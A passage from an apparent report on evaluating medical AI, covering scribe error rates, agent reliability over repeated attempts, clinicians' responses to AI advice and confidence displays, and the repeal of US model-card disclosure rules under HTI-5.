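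Written definitions probably make grading more consistent. In the experiment with paired notes, two language models graded the importance of the same facts without a rubric, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. With a rubric, agreement was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more facts.

Combining the grades into one score can hide the worst errors. UC Davis rated each type of error in a note from 0 to 5 for severity. Each note started with 4 points and lost 0.2 for each point of severity. A note with one error of the most dangerous grade (severity 5) therefore scored 3 out of 4, the same as a note with one moderate hallucination (severity 3) and one milder omission (severity 2). Reporting the number of errors at each grade is safer.

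### Which patients the average leaves out

An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 notes, or 10 per 1,000. If 45 of these are in 9,000 notes about adults and 55 are in 1,000 notes about children, the rate is 5 per 1,000 for adults and 55 per 1,000 for children. A paediatrician given only the overall figure would underestimate the rate for children by a factor of more than five.

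Real AI scribes may have this problem. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Speech recognition may also be less accurate for speakers from groups under-represented in its development, according to the review.

Small groups need their own estimate of uncertainty. If 50 of the 300 error-free notes in the earlier example were about children, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for children, compared with 1% for all 300 notes. A developer with too few cases to give a useful estimate for a group should state how many it tested, so that doctors don't mistake a lack of evidence for a good result.

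### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers report three success rates: the average for a single attempt, the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the share on which all of them succeed.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 75 administrative healthcare tasks, such as obtaining an insurer's approval for a treatment. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.9% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 30.7% of tasks and all three times on 9.3%. The 30.7% figure is useful only if somebody can recognise which attempt was right. A clinician who wants to delegate a type of task without checking each result needs the 9.3% figure.

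A report of these rates must include the number of attempts, because more attempts can only raise the at-least-once rate and lower the every-time rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks outside medicine. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but every time on only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts (58.3%) but second on succeeding every time (46.9%).

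An agent can get the same score each time it repeats a task, even when its actions differ. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each clinical task five times with identical inputs. With a setting that makes answers vary, the model Llama-3.1-8B placed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28 of them, the difference involved the dose, a recorded value or code, or the substance to be tested. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failure every time, so the score did not change.

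These were small, compressed models, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. The study also measures how often two runs of the same task produce different orders, a figure that doesn't depend on the number of attempts. For Llama at this setting, the orders differed 78% of the time.

### Do clinicians understand counts better than percentages?

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given another). A doctor has to convert them into a positive predictive value to know how far to trust an alert. Natural frequencies express the same information in counts from one group of patients, as in "of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and 16 of those 20 trigger an alert".

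*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial of several formats with 874 doctors, mostly in the UK. The doctors read about a patient with a 50% chance of a fictitious disease and a positive result from a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They had to give the new probability of disease, and the correct answer was 86%.

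| What the doctors saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text with sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios | 11.8% |
| The text and a nomogram (a chart read with a ruler) | 25.8% |
| The text and a tree of natural frequencies | 35.3% |
| The text and a graph of probability before and after the test | 39.9% |

The tree tripled the share of correct answers, but nearly two-thirds of the doctors who saw it still didn't give the right answer. Most of them (84%) could say that 300 patients with the disease had a positive test. They apparently had trouble with the next step, dividing 300 by all 350 positive results. The format may also affect treatment. Of the doctors who saw the graph, 65% would have treated the patient, compared with 56% of those who saw only text.

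Students show a similar benefit. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 45% of problems stated in natural frequencies and 7% of those stated in probabilities. Training people to translate probabilities into natural frequencies can help much more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly interpreted a positive mammogram from conditional probabilities before this training, and 87% did so after it.

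Natural frequencies work less well for two tests in a row. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students problems in two formats. For one positive test, 36.2% were right with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For two positive tests, 4.9% were right with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds and likelihood ratios.

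In all these experiments, people had to calculate a probability from information about a test. A doctor shouldn't have to do that when an alert appears. The developer or hospital can do the calculation and tell her that 16 of every 114 alerts on her ward are correct.

### A claim rewritten

Suppose a developer advertises that "99.8% of our scribe's notes are free of serious errors". With invented numbers, the same test could support a much more useful statement:

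> Two doctors with no ties to the company compared 3,000 randomly chosen drafts from version 4 with recordings of the visits, looking for omissions as well as false statements. Six drafts had an error that could seriously harm a patient if nobody corrected it. This is 2 per 1,000 notes (95% interval about 1 to 4), or one every 25 working days for a doctor who writes 20 notes a day. Four of the six left out an allergy or a medicine. Three of the six were among the 300 notes about children, a rate of 10 per 1,000 (95% interval about 3 to 29). Doctors should check that the note lists every allergy and medicine the patient mentioned before they sign it.

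## What do clinicians do with warnings and confidence figures?

A warning to check the allergies in a scribe's note protects patients only if doctors then check them. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to AI advice, confidence figures and explanations, mostly using recorded or invented cases. In two studies, endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) gave in to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice.

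### Two ways to go wrong

The better-known mistake is automation bias, which means following a system's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The opposite mistake is rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of software.

A clinician who uses a system well follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will never catch an error. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report separately what clinicians do with it.

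The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

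Part of that gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below what the participants achieved alone.

### When doctors and software disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. They judged the videos with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The paper's figures for 1,034 pairs of judgements are rearranged below.

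| Endoscopist without AI | Software | Judgements | Endoscopist right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,034 | 770 |

The software raised the endoscopists' accuracy from 69% to 74%. They switched to the right answer in 86 of the 240 cases (36%) where the software was right and they had been wrong, and to the wrong answer in 20 of the 70 cases (29%) where it was wrong and they had been right. The endoscopists weren't much good at telling when the software was right, so it helped mainly because it was right in most disagreements.

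The paper's headline figure, that endoscopists disregarded correct advice in 16% of all cases, matches its table (165 of 1,034). Its abstract also states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, and Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) repeat this in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. But the paper's tables give 31 of 710, or about 4%. The 9% is the proportion of the 122 changes of mind that were from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one even though the software was also correct.

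If the endoscopists had followed the software every time, they would have been right in 880 cases instead of 770, a large gain of 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues estimate that this would have made about 16% more cases correct, but they leave out the 55 cases in which the endoscopists were right and the software was wrong. The gain would shrink or disappear in a hospital where the software was less accurate.

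The endoscopists had one clue to the software's reliability, which was whether its marking stayed on the screen or flickered. The marking was stable in 82% of the cases where an endoscopist changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of those where the change was a mistake. When asked why they had ignored correct advice, some endoscopists could only say that it "did not feel right".

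*Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Twenty-three endoscopists classified 60 polyps as benign or premalignant, then saw the software's prediction and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. Their first answer differed from the software's prediction in 501 cases, and they adopted the prediction in 183 of them (36.5%). They followed a correct prediction or disregarded an incorrect one in 244 of the 501 cases (48.7%). The paper describes this appropriate trust as "common", although choosing at random between the two answers would have produced about the same rate.

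By a rough estimate from these totals, the endoscopists followed about 40% of the software's correct predictions and 29% of its wrong ones in cases where they had disagreed with it. This assumes that they changed their answers only in those cases.

The results were more encouraging in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, where endoscopists followed the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and the benefit outweighed the harm.

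The endoscopists in the polyp study may have resisted the software because they had already committed to an answer. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with AI, whether it was right or wrong, if they saw its advice after making their own decision. Asking doctors to answer first may therefore reduce automation bias but also lead them to reject more good advice.

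### Confidence figures in a pharmacy

Lester and colleagues tested confidence figures directly. Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the vial are the prescribed drug. In the experiment, 30 US pharmacists compared a photo of a filled vial with a reference photo and accepted or rejected the vial.

Each pharmacist did 100 mock checks with AI and 100 without, in random order. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, got "black-box" help, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half got "uncertainty-aware" help, which added a histogram of the model's probabilities for the possible identifications.

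The model normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. Its advice to accept or reject was right slightly more often, in 82 of 100 checks, because it sometimes misidentified a wrong pill but still rejected it. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were correct.

| Situation | Checks with AI | No AI | Black-box | Uncertainty-aware |
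|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display acted as a safeguard against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. But each group made only 30 of these decisions, two vials per pharmacist, and 25 were correct in one group and 23 in the other. A difference of two decisions is no evidence of a safeguard. The result in the first row is firmer because it covers 330 decisions per group.

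The researchers suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious, so they rejected more vials regardless of the AI's advice. This explanation fits the first three rows but not the fourth, where pharmacists who saw the histogram accepted more of the correct vials. There, the histogram seems to have helped them overrule a false alarm.

The black-box group had the best overall accuracy, mainly because it accepted nearly all the correctly filled vials. Which display is better for patients depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vials contain the wrong drug, that the AI's advice is right for 98% of all vials, and that pharmacists behave as they did in the experiment. With black-box help, they would let through about 8 or 9 wrong drugs and needlessly reject about 115 correct vials. With the histogram, they would let through about 4 and needlessly reject about 600.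 Each additional error caught would therefore require about 110 unnecessary second looks. This may be worthwhile if a second look takes a few seconds, but less so if the pharmacy has to refill the vial.

Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster than those with black-box help. They took 5.4 seconds versus 6.3 when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, and 7.6 seconds versus 9.3 when it wrongly rejected a correct one. Black-box help didn't save time over working alone in any situation. The pharmacists in the black-box group were about seven years older on average, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons with unaided work are also uncertain because those checks used different images.

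The polyp study also tested confidence figures. Adding a score from 0 to 100 made endoscopists less likely to adopt the software's prediction, except when the score was above 60. A score of 0 meant maximum confidence that the polyp was benign, and 100 meant maximum confidence that it was premalignant, so endoscopists may have misread low scores as low confidence. Or they may have wanted more assurance before calling a polyp harmless.

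In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, two of which examined how clinicians respond to the AI's stated certainty. In one of the two, showing clinicians this certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty. This is a serious problem for language models because they often state high confidence in wrong answers.

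### Explanations and a deliberately biased model

Regulators have called for AI to explain its outputs so that clinicians can catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

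Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

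Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it may be due to chance. A moderate benefit is still possible, though even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

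A doctor shown a heatmap has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the model is responding to age. This is difficult, particularly because the patient may really have pneumonia.

The experiment took place in 2022 and early 2023 and tested the image models and heatmaps of the time. Jackson and colleagues' review, which includes the experiment, found mixed results for explanations in general. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a visual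 explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give its reasoning in words, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heatmap. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and made a third attempt after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often showed no improvement or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The study supports the existence of a problem, but its estimates of the size are extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for the second attempt was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800.

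Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. Physicians with access to the model gained little of this advantage, perhaps because they rejected good suggestions or asked less useful questions.

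Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians managed patients, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or work with the model in a more structured way. But the paper's own experiment, in which doctors received live suggestions during simulated consultations, also showed signs of overreliance.

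### Learning from patients' outcomes

Even if explanations don't expose a faulty system, doctors might notice over time that its predictions don't come true. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups had the same chance of recovery.

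In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
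| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of 30 patients in one group and 17 of 30 in the other. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, those ten missed treatments meant about five fewer recoveries in the second group.

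The physicians may have missed the error because they treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. But a shortage of evidence can't fully explain the error. In the second experiment, they treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated. The treated and untreated patients recovered at about the same rate, and the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

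The experiments had no group without labels, so they don't show how much of the overestimate in the second experiment was due to the AI. People often believe a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. The difference of about 20 points between the two groups can only come from the labels, but a label from a human expert might have had the same effect. Relying on the label was also a reasonable way to start, since the disease was unfamiliar and there was no other information.

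Vinas and colleagues didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. They think the physicians might have given more weight to the outcomes if the AI had been described as experimental, but they did not test such a warning.

### Which form of disclosure works best?

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", can at most make a doctor less willing to follow any advice, good or bad. If a disclaimer had made the endoscopists in the Barrett's study a quarter less likely to switch to the software's answer when they disagreed with it, they would have corrected about 65 of their wrong answers instead of 86, and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones instead of 20. The net gain would have fallen from 66 correct answers to about 50. Given how often these endoscopists accepted right and wrong advice, general distrust would have helped only if the software had been wrong in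 more than about 55% of disagreements.

Overall performance figures have a similar limitation. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which sharing them increased clinicians' trust, but higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the system too little before. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group saw the algorithm's performance figures. All the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether the figures would have helped anyone reject wrong advice.

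The evidence on training is also thin. In Jackson and colleagues' review, teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust in it, and knowing about AI either didn't affect their decisions or made them worse. Roser and colleagues propose training clinicians with annotated examples of common failures and simulated cases with immediate feedback. This seems more promising than a lecture on how neural networks work, because doctors can practise overruling the system, but it is untested.

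With a specific warning, such as "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older", doctors would know when to be suspicious. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had to infer that bias from a heatmap. None of the experiments described here compared such a warning with a heatmap or a confidence figure. This is a large gap in the evidence, because precise failure entries help only if clinicians act on them. The wording of the AI's advice probably matters too. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians agreed more often with AI output that gave instructions than with output that only described findings.

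Withholding a model's prediction prevents clinicians from following a wrong one, but it also removes any help the model would have given. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell 11.3 with the biased one. At those rates, showing predictions to everyone would improve average accuracy only if the bias affected fewer than about one in five cases. A hospital that knew the model failed for patients over 80 could withhold predictions for them and keep the benefit for younger patients. If it didn't know whom the bias affected, it could only switch the model on or off for everyone.

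Letting doctors decide whether to consult the AI is a milder option. In the polyp study, endoscopists followed the AI's predictions more often when using it was optional than when it was mandatory. The study doesn't report whether they became better at choosing when to follow them.

### Trust is not accuracy

Many studies measure how much clinicians trust a system, which is easier than measuring whether they use it well. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that only 5 measured attitudes, actions and performance together. They recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians should trust a system only as far as its performance justifies.

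How much clinicians say they trust an AI can be a poor predictor of how they use it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels more closely than those who rated it lower. A separate analysis of the trial with pharmacists found that they trusted the AI more when they saw the histogram, but accepted fewer of the correct vials it approved.

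Clinicians' confidence can also change when their accuracy doesn't. When Roser and colleagues took the software away from endoscopists who had started with it, the endoscopists became less confident but no less accurate. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their confidence might mistakenly conclude that the software was improving their diagnoses.

### From experiments to practice

Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical practice. Most of the others used surveys or simulations, often with medical images. The participants knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a wrong answer. They also received wrong advice far more often than most clinicians would. The advice was wrong in 18% of the pharmacists' checks and 30% of the later mammograms. A doctor whose system is rarely wrong may have stopped checking its advice by the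 time it makes its first serious error.

Time pressure probably adds to this. One study in the review found that deadlines made clinicians less accurate on their own, but relying on AI made up for the loss. That reliance would presumably increase the damage when the AI is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of systems in actual use in which clinicians tended to overrule recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change.

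The effect of an alert can fade within a day. Baydili and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in which software that highlights possible polyps helped doctors find more precancerous growths during the first three procedures of the day, but not in later ones. The original researchers suspected that doctors had tired of repeated alerts, although the study was observational and other changes over the day could have contributed. In another study, software that warned doctors when they withdrew the colonoscope too quickly made almost no difference to their speed or the number of growths they found, probably because most already worked at an adequate pace.

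Hospitals can learn more from their own systems by recording the clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision, then checking a sample against the eventual diagnosis. This would show how often staff follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Hospitals could also share these results with clinicians. None of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review tested such feedback, but doctors would learn something from it that the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* failed to work out for themselves.

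## What must developers disclose by law?

A hospital can find out from its own cases how often staff follow a model's wrong advice, but usually only the developer knows what data the model was trained on and how it performed in testing. Since the end of 2024, US certification rules have required developers of medical record software to share some of this information, but those requirements end on 28 December 2026. The European Union is adding disclosure requirements, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

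### The US rule and its repeal

ONC, the US government's health technology office (until recently also called ASTP), certifies health record software that meets its technical criteria. Certification is voluntary for developers, but doctors and hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as the National Law Review explains. Most developers therefore have a strong financial reason to take part. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to survey data cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

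In January 2024 ONC used this influence to regulate AI. Its HTI-1 rule covered "predictive decision support interventions", which DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) describes as software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. The definition applies regardless of risk, and covers a sepsis score, a prediction of who will miss an appointment, and a language model that recommends a methotrexate dose.

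Developers who supplied such a tool with certified software mainly had to give users 31 source attributes, the facts that make up the tool's "model card", and analyse and manage the tool's risks. The rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

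The HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both duties. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the requirement that developers keep the information up to date. The change to decision support takes effect on 28 December, while some other parts of the rule start on 1 January 2027 or later.

HTI-5 undoes HTI-1 and also removes disclosure requirements that predate it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists four attributes that the certification rules already required for older decision-support tools, including the developer's name, the funding source and a citation for the underlying evidence. HTI-1 moved these into its own list of source attributes, and the older criterion expired in January 2025. HTI-5 now removes source attributes for both rule-based and predictive tools, and ONC declined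 to bring the older criterion back. Developers will therefore no longer need to cite the guideline behind an ordinary alert to keep their certification.

Developers may leave their existing model cards in place, but the certification rules will not require them to update the cards when a model changes. A doctor could then read a card for a version the hospital no longer uses. Hospitals should check the date and version on any remaining card.

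### ONC's case for removing model cards

ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what providers need. It also expects cheaper certification to attract more competitors and give providers more choice. The agency estimates savings of about $108 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value over all future years at a 7% discount rate. That estimate covers the whole rule, which drops 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it doesn't show what model cards cost.

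Developers' savings may not lower what hospitals pay. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest the savings in new technology instead of cutting their prices.

ONC gave four reasons specific to model cards when it proposed the change in December 2025. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the proposal, sets them out in its letter to the agency:

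- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute.
- The benefits that ONC predicted in 2024 had not appeared. It found no published research showing that model cards had helped health care organisations evaluate AI or use it well.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme sell similar products without the same duties, which certified developers called "unacceptable".
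- Removing the requirement would promote innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and anti-discrimination law, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Clinicians probably do ignore most model cards, as the clinicians Mingels interviewed expected their colleagues to. The point about research is much weaker, because developers had been under the requirement for just under a year when ONC published its proposal. That is hardly enough time to design a study of the requirement's effects, let alone publish one.

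ONC could also have collected better evidence itself. Record software can log which screens people open, so the agency could have asked developers how often people opened model cards and whether they were doctors or members of a hospital's safety team.

### The objections

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but asked the agency to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports.

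Some commenters also disputed ONC's assumption about who model cards are for, arguing that the main readers are the people who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. If one pharmacist reads a card before a purchase and finds that the developers never tested the model on children, every paediatrician in the hospital benefits without reading the card. The requirement can therefore be useful even if few clinicians read the cards.

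The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into hospital algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals told his staff that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, and some said vendors withheld important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data without checking how that affected bias.

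These findings support the view that hospitals need more information, but they don't show that model cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to comply with HTI-1, so some hospitals may have been describing a time when they had no model cards.

Bonta also cites a survey by CHAI, the coalition whose draft model card was compared earlier, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. However, the respondents were members of an organisation that promotes model cards, and people can value information they never read. Thirty-six health systems had deployed CHAI's cards by choice, which is stronger evidence of demand.

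Bonta responds to the complaint about unequal treatment by arguing that ONC should not set its standards by what the least regulated companies do. The inequality is still a problem for hospitals. HTI-1 let developers of record software list the attributes of an outside company's tool as unavailable, so a hospital could get a full card for one sepsis model and a blank one for a competing model. A broader law would have fixed this, whereas repeal treats the two products equally by making both cards optional.

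Bonta argues that if clinicians have trouble using the cards, ONC should improve them instead of dropping them. This is his most persuasive point, because a developer could complete a whole card without mentioning a specific failure like the insulin error. There is evidence that doctors ignored HTI-1's cards, but they might not ignore a one-line warning about that failure.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention model cards. ONC may return to model cards in its next rule, HTI-6, which could appear in draft before the end of 2026.

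### Contracts, discrimination law and state law

Now that the certification duty is gone, a US hospital that wants a model card will mostly have to ask for one in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A hospital could also ask for the failure entries described earlier, with a deadline for reporting new ones.

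Large health systems can probably get such terms. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask for. Commenters also warned that developers could start selling removed features as optional extras. ONC replied that customers are probably already paying for these features and could now see what each one costs.

Contracts can also give buyers access to information that developers would rather keep private. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help it decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The agency didn't announce this, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the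 records. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians must therefore have approved more than half of the requests that the software did not. A private hospital's records of this kind would not normally become public.

Anti-discrimination law still applies, but mainly to the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health care providers to discriminate against patients on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, and requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs that measure these characteristics. The California Department of Justice argues that this becomes much harder without model cards, because they list a tool's inputs.

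Even a complete list can miss the problem, because an input that doesn't measure race, such as a pulse oximeter reading, can carry information about a patient's ethnicity. A model that misses sepsis equally often in every group may not break this law. Anti-discrimination law is therefore a poor substitute for a general duty to disclose failures.

State law also tends to govern how organisations use AI. In California, Bonta's office says a provider could break existing law by using generative AI to draft patient notes that contain false or misleading information, or by double-booking patients because software predicts that they are the "type of person" to miss appointments. The second example resembles a real case, in which the University of California San Francisco found that a tool for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients.

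These rules give hospitals a reason to demand information from developers, but they don't require developers to supply it. Developers face more direct risk from what they choose to publish, as a Texas settlement over misleading claims shows.

### When FDA rules apply

FDA regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these conditions:

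1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

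Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A tool that suggests a methotrexate dose to a doctor could meet all four if it shows the data and reasoning behind its suggestion. A sepsis alert is less likely to meet the fourth because the decision is urgent.

The developer first judges whether its own product is exempt, and it doesn't need FDA's permission to sell exempt software. A hospital may therefore be using a tool that no regulator has examined.

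In its January 2026 guidance, FDA relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, such software generally counted as a device, because a list of options leaves a clinician more room for judgement. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The methotrexate tool shows why this is risky. If the record lacks the dosing frequency, the software can't establish that only one option is appropriate, yet its single recommendation of 10 mg a day looks authoritative.

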